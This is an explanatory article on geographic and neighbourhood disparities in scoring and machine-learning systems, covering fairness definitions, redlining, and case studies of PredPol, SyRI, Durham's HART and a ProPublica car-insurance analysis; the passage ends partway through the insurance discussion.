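# Geographic and neighbourhood disparities in the predictions of machine-learning systems, and how they are detected

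## What does it mean for a model to treat places differently?

A machine-learning model is a rule, derived by a computer from past records, that turns facts about a person into a score or a decision. Banks, insurers, police forces, hospitals, school authorities and aid agencies use such models to rank people, set prices and choose whom to help or investigate. The results often differ between neighbourhoods or regions, even when the model's inputs include neither race nor income. Researchers study these differences in terms of spatial fairness, which requires a model's outcomes, or its errors, to be statistically independent of location. A gap between places can have a good reason, so much of the debate is about what to measure and what would justify a gap.

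A bank that makes small loans might use a model fitted to its earlier loans to estimate, from an applicant's income, debts and address, the chance that she will repay. The bank lends to everyone whose score passes a cut-off. Two applicants with the same income and debts could live five kilometres apart, and only one of them might get the loan. The refusal alone doesn't show whether the bank has a sound reason for treating them differently. If a large employer has just closed in the refused applicant's district, people there probably are more likely to miss payments. But the bank may also have made so few loans there that its estimate is little better than a guess, or lenders may have avoided the area for decades because of who lived there.

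### Areal units

Models seldom use an address directly. A bank, for example, converts it into a code for the surrounding area, then applies what it knows about that area (past defaults, house prices, average income) to everyone who lives there. An area with defined boundaries for which someone reports data is called an areal unit.

In the United States, the places compared are usually census areas or ZIP codes. According to the Census Bureau's *Geography Program Glossary*, a census tract generally has between 1,200 and 8,000 residents, with an optimum of 4,000, and the Bureau tries to keep its boundaries stable from one census to the next. Tracts are divided into block groups of 600 to 3,000 people. ZIP codes follow mail delivery and have no target population. *Census Tracts*, a help page from the data company Lightcast, lists about 40,000 ZIP codes and about 73,000 tracts. ZIP codes therefore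 average a little over 8,000 residents, but their populations vary widely, and some serve only post-office boxes. The Census Bureau publishes ZIP code statistics for approximate areas built from whole census blocks, usually assigning each block the ZIP code most common among its addresses. When a company's prices by ZIP code are matched to census figures on race, the two sets of data therefore cover slightly different areas.

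British postcodes are far smaller. Ordnance Survey's *Code-Point Technical Specification* gives an average of 15 addresses per postcode unit and a maximum of 100, so a full postcode narrows someone down to one of a few dozen people.

Small geographic units reveal more about each resident, but rates computed for them are based on fewer cases. If eight people in a postcode apply for a loan and the bank refuses two, the refusal rate is 25%; one more refusal would make it 37.5%. Results also depend on where the boundaries are drawn, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem.

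### Outcomes, errors and calibration

To compare two neighbourhoods, Hill and Vale, let A be the applicant's area and S her score. D = 1 means the bank lends, and Y = 1 means the applicant would repay. "Positive" here always refers to the favourable class. Writers on credit often use it for default instead, which swaps the meaning of false positives and false negatives.

The easiest thing to compare is outcomes. The share of applicants who get the favourable result is the positive rate, and the share within one area is the local positive rate. Statistical parity holds when the local positive rate is the same everywhere:

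P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b), for all areas a and b.

An auditor can check for parity in decision rates using only decisions and locations, without knowing the right decision for any individual. Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, give the example of a lender that approves 40% of the people who frequent a certain combination of city areas and 60% of everyone else. However, a careless decision maker can pass this check. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses diligently in one and carelessly in the other. Parity holds, but the carelessly chosen recruits do worse on average, and their group acquires a bad track record.

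Errors are a separate matter. Equal opportunity holds when the model recognises people whose true class is the positive one at the same rate in every area:

Under one definition, equal opportunity, a model treats places the same if cases whose true outcome is positive are equally likely to receive a positive prediction in every area. Formally, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b) for all areas a and b, where D is the model's prediction, Y is the true outcome and A is the area. The model treats two areas differently if these probabilities differ.

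This requires the auditor to know who would have repaid, and a bank never finds that out about the people it turned away. Lettich and colleagues also caution that a model can perform badly in a region for reasons they regard as unrelated to fairness, such as scarce local training data or noisy records. Whether those reasons are unrelated to fairness is debatable, because an applicant whom the bank refuses because it lacks local data has still lost the loan.

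Calibration concerns the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. Scores are calibrated in every area when, among people with score s, a share s does repay, wherever they live:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every area a.

A score of 0.9 then means the same thing in Hill and in Vale. If Vale residents with a score of 0.6 actually repaid 80% of the time, the model would be understating their chance of repaying, and a cut-off of 0.7 would reject people who should pass.

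The criteria can conflict when applied to the same people. Suppose that 100 people apply in each neighbourhood, and that 74 of Hill's applicants and 42 of Vale's would repay. From incomes and debts, the bank can sort applicants into those with a 90% chance of repaying and those with a 10% chance, and these estimates are accurate in both places. Hill has 80 applicants with a 90% chance and 20 with a 10% chance, while Vale has 40 and 60. The table shows four ways of deciding on these invented applicants. The cut-off is 50%, except under equal quotas, where the bank takes the 60 best-scoring applicants from each neighbourhood and breaks ties by lot.

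| Way of deciding | Approved, Hill | Approved, Vale | Repayers approved, Hill | Repayers approved, Vale | Scores calibrated in each area? | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scores, one cut-off | 80 | 40 | 72 of 74 (97%) | 36 of 42 (86%) | Yes | 12 of 120 loans |
| Individual scores, equal quotas | 60 | 60 | 54 of 74 (73%) | 38 of 42 (90%) | Yes | 28 of 120 loans |
| Neighbourhood average as everyone's score | 100 | 0 | 74 of 74 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) | Yes | 26 of 100 loans |
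| One score, 0.58, for all | 100 | 100 | 74 of 74 (100%) | 42 of 42 (100%) | No | 84 of 200 loans |

With individual scores and one cut-off, people with the same score get the same answer in either neighbourhood, but statistical parity fails by 40 points. Equal opportunity also fails, because more of the people in Vale who would repay have low scores. Equal quotas restore parity, but equal opportunity then fails in the other direction. The bank now refuses 20 people in Hill who have a 90% chance of repaying and lends to 20 in Vale who have a 10% chance, 18 of whom default. It is far from clear that the quota helps these borrowers. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that borrowers who default face fees, penalties and damaged credit. Giving every applicant a score of 0.58 satisfies both parity and equal opportunity but is useless to the bank.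 That score is right on average over the 200 applicants, but too low for Hill and too high for Vale.

Corbett-Davies and Goel cite a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that a score generally cannot be calibrated for every group and also have the same average among repayers in every group, and the same average among non-repayers in every group. The exceptions are when prediction is perfect or the groups have equal repayment rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that gaps in error rates reveal more about how risk is distributed than about the quality of the decisions, and they would usually prefer a single cut-off on the most accurate scores available. *Classification* contains the counterargument that error rates show who is harmed by the mistakes, and that publishing them gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data.

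Calibration guarantees little. The model in the row for neighbourhood averages has calibrated scores, yet it refuses every applicant in Vale, including the 42 who would repay. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a similar case, in which a bank wants to avoid Black applicants. These applicants live in ZIP codes with relatively high default rates, but Black and white residents of the same ZIP code default about equally often. The bank scores on ZIP code alone and ignores everything else it knows. Its scores pass a calibration test by race, and it can cite them to refuse nearly all its Black applicants. It loses money because it turns away good customers. An inexperienced designer can produce the same result unintentionally by leaving out useful predictors.

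### Redlining

Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* (2023) defines redlining as the practice of denying people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify. American lenders did this widely, above all in Black neighbourhoods, and the federal government helped make it systematic. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which began insuring mortgages in 1934, avoided neighbourhoods where Black people lived or might come to live, and its 1938 manual warned against "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups". The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) uses records of more than 16,000 loans in three cities to correct the popular account, which blames the maps of another agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), that coloured such neighbourhoods red. The HOLC had made 90% of its loans before it began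 mapping, and it lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers. In contrast, the paper found only 25 Black households in Baltimore with FHA-insured loans between 1935 and 1940. Congress outlawed racially motivated redlining in the Fair Housing Act of 1968, and in 1977 the Community Reinvestment Act affirmed that banks must serve the low- and moderate-income areas where they operate.

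### Location as a proxy, and location as the thing protected

Someone can object to redlining on two quite different grounds, and the choice decides what an auditor should measure.

On one view, treating places differently is wrong when it is a way of treating people differently by race. The Federal Reserve Board takes this view when it enforces the law. Its definition of redlining, quoted by Federal Reserve History, is unequal access to credit, or unequal terms, because of the race, national origin or other prohibited characteristic of an area's residents. Race is a protected attribute, meaning that the law forbids basing certain decisions on it. Location is a proxy variable, an input that is not itself protected but carries information about an attribute that is. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Spatial Fairness*, list race, national origin, gender and source of income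 as characteristics that correlate with location in the United States. An auditor who holds this view compares racial groups and uses areas only to find them.

The other view is that nobody should fare worse because of where they live, whoever their neighbours are. Lettich and colleagues treat spatial fairness as ordinary group fairness with location as the protected attribute. *Models and Mechanisms for Spatial Data Fairness* (Shaham and Ghinita, 2022) also works with location itself. It distinguishes decisions that depend on distance from a point, such as a shop's vouchers for nearby customers, from decisions that depend on the zone a person is in.

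The two views can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose that half the applicants in every area are Black and half are white, and that a lender approves 70% of the white applicants and 50% of the Black applicants in each area. Every area then has a local positive rate of 60%, so a comparison of places shows no disparity despite the 20-point gap between races. Conversely, a remote farming district with the same ethnic make-up as the rest of the country may get systematically worse scores, which only a comparison of places will reveal.

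Saxena and colleagues argue for protecting location directly. American law typically protects characteristics that people did not choose and cannot change, and courts have extended this protection to traits that nobody should have to change. For many poor families, they argue, a home address is close to being such a trait. Landlords turn away tenants with housing vouchers, so even families who could afford a better-off neighbourhood often cannot move there. Two Illinois legislators have proposed barring insurers from using ZIP codes to set rates, one in a bill that failed and the other in a bill introduced in 2023.

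Saxena and colleagues fault Shaham and Ghinita's definitions for leaving out legally protected attributes, since a decision based on location alone is not unlawful in the United States. A claimant would ordinarily have to show disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. Saxena and colleagues also object to proposals to replace sharp boundaries with gradual ones. A family that knows exactly where a school district ends can make sacrifices to live inside it. A blurred line would take that option away, while richer families could still buy homes well within the district or pay for private schools.

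Location is sometimes plainly relevant. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) contrast flood insurance, which can hardly cost the same in a desert as in a region of heavy rain, with a credit score that drops because the applicant lives in a low-income neighbourhood. Location reflects a physical risk in the flood case, but they argue that in the credit case it only stands in for economic disadvantage. The district with the closed factory is harder to classify, because local unemployment may well predict missed payments, but the applicant did nothing to cause it.

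Most of this work assumes that a person has one location, usually home. Lettich and colleagues question this because the places where people work, shop and worship can reveal as much about them as their address. In their example, a lender with a 40% approval rate disfavours people who each week visit a certain place of worship, a discount supermarket and a particular residential block. An audit by home address could miss that group entirely if its members live across the city.

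None of these definitions depends on machine learning. *Classification* uses the body mass index, weight divided by the square of height, as an example of a risk score that doesn't need to be fitted to data, and notes that it tends to overstate the risk for taller people. Some of the best-known disputes about neighbourhoods concern scoring formulas like this, simple enough to calculate by hand, and others concern models fitted to records. The case accounts below state which kind was used, because this affects what can be done about the problem. The owner of a formula can find the weight on location and change it. In a fitted model, location may influence the predictions through dozens of inputs, none of them obviously geographic.

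## Which neighbourhoods have policing and fraud-detection models singled out?

Police forces and welfare agencies use models to decide where to look for wrongdoing. In the best-documented cases, the extra attention mostly went to poorer neighbourhoods and, in the United States, to Black and Latino ones. The quality of the evidence varies. Journalists obtained millions of forecasts from the American product PredPol and could compare areas directly. The best source on the Dutch system SyRI is a court judgment that lists the districts where officials used it.

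### PredPol

PredPol forecasts where crimes will happen, not who will commit them. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it from an algorithm for predicting earthquake aftershocks and released it in 2011. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) explains the method. A police department feeds its crime reports into the software and chooses which offences to forecast. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past reports, and does not use race or income. For each shift it marks boxes on a map, each 500 feet square, about the size of a city block. The company advises officers to "get in the box" when they have free time.

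The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, did this work with the technology site Gizmodo. They found the forecasts in a cloud storage folder that the company had left open without a password. They kept only American police and sheriff's departments with at least six months of data, and dropped forecasts from dates when a department wasn't using the product. That left more than 5.9 million forecasts for 38 departments, made between February 2018 and January 2021.

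The Markup (2021) counted the forecasts in every census block group of each jurisdiction, including those with none. It then checked whether each racial or income group made up a larger share of the population in the 5% of block groups with the most forecasts than in the whole jurisdiction. The table gives the results. The last column is a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when areas with more forecasts tend to have more residents from the group.

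| Group | Jurisdictions (of 38) where the group's share was higher in the most-targeted block groups | Median rank correlation with number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 0.16 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 0.14 |
| Asian residents | 13 | −0.07 |
| White residents | 8 | −0.26 |
| Households under $45,000 a year | 27 | 0.27 |
| Households over $200,000 a year | 8 | −0.21 |

If the forecasts were unrelated to race, each group's share would exceed its jurisdiction-wide share in very roughly half the places, so the Latino figure, 21 of 38, is weak evidence on its own. The figures for white residents and for poor households are much harder to explain by chance. White residents were also over-represented in the least-targeted block groups in 28 jurisdictions. The correlations are modest, partly because each forecast covers about one block, while a block group contains 28 on average.

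The Markup examined individual blocks in 135 block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census. In 89 of them, the most-targeted blocks had a higher concentration of Black and Latino residents than the block group as a whole. In one majority-white block group in the Northridge area of Los Angeles, all the forecasts were for a block whose residents were almost all Latino. These 135 make up about 2% of the block groups in the data, so the result is only suggestive.

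Ten jurisdictions did not fit the general pattern. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many forecasts were for shopping-centre car parks in affluent white neighbourhoods, and in Piscataway, New Jersey, many were for drink-driving and traffic offences on main roads. The Markup's method counts such forecasts as targeting the people who live nearby, even when the forecast location itself has no residents.

Jacksonville, Texas, and Elgin, Illinois, were among the places with the largest gaps. Over 614 days, the software forecast an assault about five times a day at the Sweet Union Apartments, a public housing complex in Jacksonville. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. In Elgin, the area around a 111-unit low-income complex received 2,900 forecasts in 29 months, while a majority-white area four miles away received 154. Elgin's deputy police chief called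 this "bias-by-proxy", and the department has stopped using the software.

The company accepted that the forecasts appeared to come from its software, but its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data incomplete and erroneous. He said that Jacksonville had received extra forecasts because it set up too many shifts, and that the files for at least 20 departments included forecasts generated for internal testing after those departments had stopped using the software. The Markup had already discarded forecasts from outside the dates of use, but it kept Jacksonville's because the police there had received them. MacDonald responded to the disparity by saying that the software holds no demographic information and that some areas got more forecasts because their residents reported more crime.

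He is probably right in part, though that does not make the forecasts neutral. The federal Bureau of Justice Statistics has found that white victims of violent crime are less likely to go to the police than Black or Latino victims, and that people earning $50,000 or more report crimes 12% less often than people earning $25,000 or less. Two areas with equal crime can therefore get unequal numbers of forecasts. But a 12% gap is far too small to explain a nineteenfold difference like Elgin's. Real differences in crime may explain much of the rest. So may officers' own activity, because the crime reports include incidents that officers record themselves. The Markup's comparison can't separate these causes because it compares forecasts with the make-up of the population, not with the amount of crime. Four departments also ignored the company's advice and forecast drug offences, even though police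 enforce drug laws unevenly. A 2016 simulation with drug records from Oakland, California, had already shown that such forecasts concentrate on Black and Latino areas.

The founders knew about the problem. In 2018 a team led by one of them calculated that if Indianapolis had used the algorithm, its Latino residents would have faced two to four times as much patrolling as white residents, and its Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The team devised a more even version, which was less accurate than the original but which the team said might still be better than human forecasts. The company did not adopt it. MacDonald objected that the neighbourhoods where people most often fall victim to crime would have been less well protected. He has a point if patrols prevent crime, but residents who see patrols mainly as a source of stops and arrests would weigh the change differently.

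There is little evidence that the forecasts changed what police did. In the 11 departments that released arrest records, arrests in the forecast areas were about as frequent on days with a forecast as on days without one. Areas with many forecasts also had high arrest rates, which suggests that the software mostly pointed officers to places they already went. The founders had also reported, from Los Angeles data, that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. That finding compares the software with existing practice, which may itself be skewed. In 26 of the 29 jurisdictions with usable figures, police arrested Black people at a higher rate than white people.

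### How often PredPol's forecasts came true

Testing the forecasts is difficult because a patrol may prevent the crime that the software predicted. This problem matters little in Plainfield, New Jersey, where officials told The Markup that the department had bought the software but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) excludes the few boxes that officers had visited and compares the other 23,631 forecasts with crime reports from February to December 2018. It counts a forecast as correct if police received a report of the right type of crime in the right place and shift. It also enlarges the boxes to 600 feet square, which favours the company. Of 5,722 forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 (0.6%) were correct. Of more than 10,000 burglary forecasts, 0.1% were correct.

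These percentages make the software look worse than it was. Plainfield recorded 336 crimes of the types the software was forecasting, a little over one a day, and the software issued 80 boxes a day. Even if a box had anticipated every crime, fewer than 2% of the boxes would have been correct. A better measure is the share of crimes that a box anticipated, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. The Markup judged the software slightly better than choosing locations at random. A proper test would compare the 10% with the share that 80 boxes a day would have anticipated if placed at random or on the previous year's worst blocks.

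The low rate still matters to people who live in the boxes, because if officers had followed the forecasts, they would have gone to the same places repeatedly for crimes that nobody then reported. Only 41% of victims of violent crime told the police, according to a 2019 federal report, but adjusting for this would still leave the rate for robbery and assault below 2%.

### Who gets the police response in Chicago

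The PredPol data show where software would have sent officers. Victor Rotaru, Ishanu Chattopadhyay and colleagues at the University of Chicago (2022) instead used a forecasting model to study how the police respond after crimes happen. They divided Chicago into tiles about 1,000 feet across and fitted the model to public records of violent and property crime. For each tile, the model learns which earlier events elsewhere in the city tend to precede a crime there, without assuming that the nearest places matter most. It forecasts crime about a week ahead.

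The accuracy of "about 90%" in the University of Chicago's *Algorithm predicts crime a week in advance* means that, given one case with a crime and one without, the model gives the first a higher score about nine times in ten. In Chicago, fewer than half of the forecasts of a crime were correct, even counting those where the crime came up to a day early or late. The figure can't be compared with Plainfield's, because the team left out tiles where crime was rare.

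The team had modelled arrests separately from crimes, so it could raise the simulated crime rate by 10% and see how the forecast arrests changed. They rose in wealthier areas and fell in poorer ones. The team then looked for the same pattern in the raw records. Reported crime in Chicago rises from February to the summer by a similar percentage in rich and poor areas, but over the same months arrests per crime rose in the wealthier communities and fell elsewhere. Simulations for seven other cities, run without arrest data, gave a related result.

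Chattopadhyay argues that a rise in crime strains the police, who then concentrate on wealthy areas and draw resources away from poor ones. The data fit this explanation but don't record where officers were. Arrests also depend on whether victims and witnesses cooperate, and trust in the police differs between neighbourhoods. If cooperation in poorer areas falls when crime rises, arrests there could drop even if the police moved no resources away.

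This finding and the PredPol analysis, in which poor areas got too much attention, can both hold, because a neighbourhood can have officers passing through all day and still see few arrests after a burglary. How to respond to the finding is disputed. According to *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), a paper on the contested use of this result, the Chicago team proposed reallocating patrols according to need. The team warned, however, that people could misread its findings as a case for heavier enforcement in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Chattopadhyay has said that police should not use the tool to swarm areas in advance of crime. As of 2024, no police department had deployed it.

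### SyRI and the Dutch "problem districts"

Dutch authorities used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) to look for people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour-law fraud, and officials picked the neighbourhoods before the software ran. Municipalities, the tax administration, benefit agencies and others could form an alliance and ask the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to link their files on work, tax, property, housing, benefits and much else. The system gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and anyone who scored above a cut-off was a potential hit. Staff at the labour inspectorate reviewed the hits before the minister issued a risk report, which marked a person as worth investigating. The State gave the example of someone who claims welfare as a single householder but a healthcare allowance as half of a married couple.

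The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), reports that government anti-fraud teams ran 160 projects between 2008 and 2014, 22 of them with SyRI or its forerunners. Of the 21 that the teams completed, 19 were "neighbourhood-oriented", meaning that investigators checked several addresses in a chosen neighbourhood. Projects after SyRI gained a legal basis included ones in Rotterdam's Afrikaander neighbourhood, Bloemhof and Hillesluis, in Schalkwijk in Haarlem, and in "vulnerable neighbourhoods" in Capelle aan den IJssel. At the hearing, the State confirmed that it had applied SyRI only to so-called problem districts.

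Civil rights groups, two individual citizens and a trade union confederation sued. They argued that searching only in such districts makes officials more likely to find irregularities there than elsewhere, which confirms the districts' bad reputation, even for residents the system never flags. The United Nations Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty supported them. The State replied that the law limited which bodies could take part and which data they could use, that its inspectorate had validated the risk model, and that people checked the results. The minister had described the neighbourhood projects as a way to improve living conditions and offer care to people who avoid it.

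The court ruled against the State in February 2020, but on narrower grounds than the claimants' argument about neighbourhoods. It accepted that fighting fraud was a sufficiently pressing need, and held that using SyRI only in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate. However, the State disclosed neither the indicators nor the model, so nobody could check whether the system was making links based on low socio-economic status or an immigrant background, which the court saw as a real risk. It found that the law was not transparent or verifiable enough and so breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and declared that the law had no binding effect.

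The court did not find that SyRI discriminated. Comparing error rates between districts would have required results from ordinary and wealthy neighbourhoods as well, and the State had never run the system there.

### HART and the postcode

Police in Durham, in north-east England, used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to rate people they had arrested as at high, moderate or low risk of reoffending. Location was one of its 34 inputs. People rated as moderate risk, but not those rated as high risk, could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let them avoid prosecution if they completed it. The police and University of Cambridge statisticians fitted HART to about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012. HART is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 509, according to *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*.

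Durham police's HART tool included postcode among its inputs. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, stress that most of the predictors concerned a person's criminal history. The team, which included a Durham police officer and one of the tool's developers, also says that HART only advised custody officers, who kept their discretion. Fair Trials, a campaign group that wants such tools banned, reports in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* that the force also bought postcode profiles from the data company Experian. The profiles had names such as "Asian Heritage", "Crowded Kaleidoscope" and "Low Income Workers", and the last group were supposedly heavy television viewers. A 2017 study of HART, which Fair Trials quotes, conceded that postcode could be an indirect measure of deprivation. It also warned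 that targeting high-risk postcodes could produce more arrests there and so feed back into later versions of the model. Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing* mentions that the force was removing some of the postcode data.

Fair Trials learned through a freedom of information request that the force had assessed 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021, and that about 15% of the assessments rated the person high risk. On custody records from 2013 that the developers had held back, HART put 62.8% of people in the right category, but only 52.7% of those who turned out to be high risk. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports a later comparison on people whom police took into custody in 2016 and 2017. HART was right 53.8% of the time, slightly more often than custody officers, who were right 52.2% of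 the time. Fair Trials likens this to flipping a coin, which is too harsh because HART had three categories and random guessing would be right less than half the time.

All these accuracy figures are for the force's area as a whole, so they don't show whether HART wrongly rated people from poor postcodes as high risk more often than other people, which an auditor would want to know. They also don't show how much postcode contributed to the forecasts, and this is hard to work out by reading the model because its trees contain more than 4.2 million interdependent decision points.

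### What remains in 2026

All three systems that authorities used have been discontinued. SyRI ended after a court ruled against it. Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, according to Thompson, or in 2021, according to Fair Trials, saying that keeping the model up to date and within legal and ethical rules took too many resources. Geolitica announced that it would close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, hired its engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product, but said it had not bought the forecasting model's source code. Of the 13 police departments that answered The Markup in 2021, 11 said they had already stopped using Geolitica's software, and a sergeant in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said officers there learned nothing new from it.

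Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. The Act's preamble lists place of residence among the characteristics on which nobody should be judged in this way. The ban does not cover tools that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime from objective, verifiable facts. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission took the view that the ban also does not, in principle, cover forecasts about places, because they assess no particular individual. The Commission added that the ban could apply if police used an area's score to rate a specific person.

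A product like PredPol would probably be lawful under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, while a tool that rated people by postcode profile alone would not. HART falls somewhere between the two because it relied mostly on criminal records and left the decision to an officer. This distinction may matter less to residents than to lawyers, because an officer sent to a block by software still has to decide whom to stop there, and most of the people on that block live on it.

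The Act does not bind the police in Britain. The government there plans to use AI to predict crime and allocate police resources before 2030, according to *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing* (Jiang, Liberatore and Preece, 2026). The paper also cites a randomised trial in Montevideo, where an American forecasting system produced no statistically significant reduction in crime compared with the work of local analysts. Forecasts about individuals also continue. A UK government study has compared models that predict which people already known to the Probation Service will commit serious violence, and examined how much local police data add to the prediction.

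## How do credit, insurance and home-value models differ between neighbourhoods?

Insurers, lenders and property-valuation firms also use models that treat neighbourhoods differently, and their results can be checked against more reliable evidence than crime reports. Insurers know what they paid in claims, lenders know who repaid, and houses sell for known prices. An auditor with those records could test whether a neighbourhood gets a worse result than its risk warrants. But companies publish very little of this data, so most auditors use substitutes, and most disputes are about how good those substitutes are.

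### Car insurance in four American states

American car insurers set prices with an actuarial formula that adjusts a base rate for the driver's record, age, address and other factors. The formula is not a machine-learned model, although some companies use machine learning to work out parts of it. Most states forbid "unfairly discriminatory" rates, defined as price differences that "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". Insurers in those states can therefore charge more in a Black neighbourhood if claims there cost more. In 2015 the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, found that premiums averaged 70% higher in mostly African-American neighbourhoods than in other areas. An insurers' trade association replied that rates were "color-blind and solely based on risk".

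In April 2017 the news organisation ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports tested that reply. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* sets out the method. The reporters asked regulators in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., for claims data by ZIP code, and only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied any. They then calculated a measure of risk for each ZIP code:

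Average loss = dollars that insurers paid out on liability claims ÷ number of insured cars.

Liability insurance covers injury and damage that a driver causes to other people, and most states require it. The reporters got the prices from Quadrant Information Services, which sells insurance quotes by ZIP code. To hold the driver constant, they priced a policy for a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry.

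For each company, the reporters fitted two smooth curves of premium against average loss, one for minority ZIP codes and one for the rest. They averaged each curve over the ZIP codes with high losses (above $250 a car, or $200 in Illinois) and divided the minority average by the other. A ratio of 1.10 means the same driver paid 10% more in minority areas of broadly similar risk. They counted a ZIP code as minority if more than 66% of its residents were not white in Texas, or more than 50% in Illinois and Missouri. In California, they used the state regulator's existing list of 145 "underserved" ZIP codes, which also had below-median incomes and many uninsured drivers.

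| Area | Years of claims data | Companies | Companies with a gap of about 10% or more | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2007–2011 | 21 | 8 | −2% to +33% |
| Texas | 2011–2015 | 18 | 9 | +1% to +15% |
| Missouri | 2011–2015 | 25 | 21 | −1% to +41% |
| Illinois | 2012–2014 | 34 | 33 | +9% to +110% |
| Chicago only | 2012–2014 | 34 | 8 | −1% to +19% |

The counts overstate the number of independent cases, because large insurers sell through several subsidiaries. The eight companies counted in California belong to three groups: Liberty Mutual, Nationwide and USAA. The gap is more widespread in Missouri, where the only four companies without one are all part of USAA. In Illinois the gap was about the same at every level of risk. In the other three states it appeared only in the riskiest ZIP codes, where premiums rose with losses in minority areas but stayed about level in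 whiter ones.

The two Illinois rows cover the same companies. State Farm's main company charged 19% more in risky minority ZIP codes across the state, but very slightly less within Chicago. Since 1972 Illinois has required each insurer to charge a single price for bodily-injury cover throughout the city, although prices for property damage can still vary. Many insurers charged everyone in Chicago a high price, whatever the local risk. The city contains a third of the state's minority neighbourhoods, so this appears as a racial gap statewide even though white Chicagoans pay the high price too. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether Black drivers in Chicago are compared with white drivers elsewhere in the city or with white drivers elsewhere in the state whose areas have similar losses.

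ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* compares East Garfield Park, a poor and mostly minority area of Chicago, with the city's affluent and largely white Lake View. Insurers paid out less per car on liability claims in East Garfield Park (about $172 a year) than in Lake View ($216). Yet Geico Casualty quoted the same 30-year-old woman $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View. Poverty doesn't explain every case. Safeco, a Liberty Mutual subsidiary, charged 13% more in View Park, a wealthy Black enclave of Los Angeles, than in a mainly white suburb with comparable losses.

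### The dispute over the loss data

Within days of the study's publication, James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, accused the reporters of making a basic actuarial mistake by comparing the losses of all drivers in a ZIP code with the premium of one person (*Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*, 2017). ProPublica and Consumer Reports replied that they had compared average premiums between areas with similar accident costs, and had found consistent results when they repeated the analysis for more than 40 kinds of driver (Insurance Journal, *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism*, 2017).

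That answers the worry that one driver was unrepresentative, but it doesn't fully answer Lynch, because the people who live in two areas may differ. Two ZIP codes could have the same average loss if one has careful drivers on dangerous roads and the other has careless drivers on safe roads. An insurer that already adjusts its prices for individual driving records should then charge the same careful driver more in the first ZIP code. Using a different driver profile doesn't remove this problem, and testing for it would require claims data broken down by type of driver.

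The amount of cover people buy also affects the comparison. California counts payouts only up to a standard minimum level of cover, but for the other three states the reporters had only the full payouts, which are larger where people buy more cover. If drivers in whiter, richer areas buy higher limits, their areas will look riskier than they are, and minority areas will look overcharged. This may partly explain why the gaps were smaller in California than in Illinois and Missouri, though California also regulates insurers much more tightly.

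The California Department of Insurance objected that one insurer's losses in a ZIP code can differ greatly from the industry average. ProPublica agreed but thought such differences were unlikely to consistently make minority areas look overcharged. Its reporters had found Nationwide's own figures in a 2015 filing, and these correlated only moderately with the state's (0.43, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But when the reporters used Nationwide's figures to measure risk, the gap for its Allied subsidiary grew from 14% to 21%. This is the study's best evidence against the department's objection, although it comes from one insurer in one state.

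Noise in the loss figures is a more serious problem than the reporters allowed. Average loss explained little of the variation in premiums: for Geico Casualty in Illinois, 11% among minority ZIP codes and 32% among the others. ProPublica took this as a sign that premiums are only weakly related to risk, but it could also mean that a few years of claims are a poor measure of risk. If minority areas do have higher losses on average, then when a minority and a white ZIP code have the same recorded loss, the minority one is more likely to have had unusually low losses in those years. An insurer with better information would be right to charge more there. Fair pricing would then produce a gap at equal recorded risk, though gaps of 30% or 40% seem too large to explain this way.

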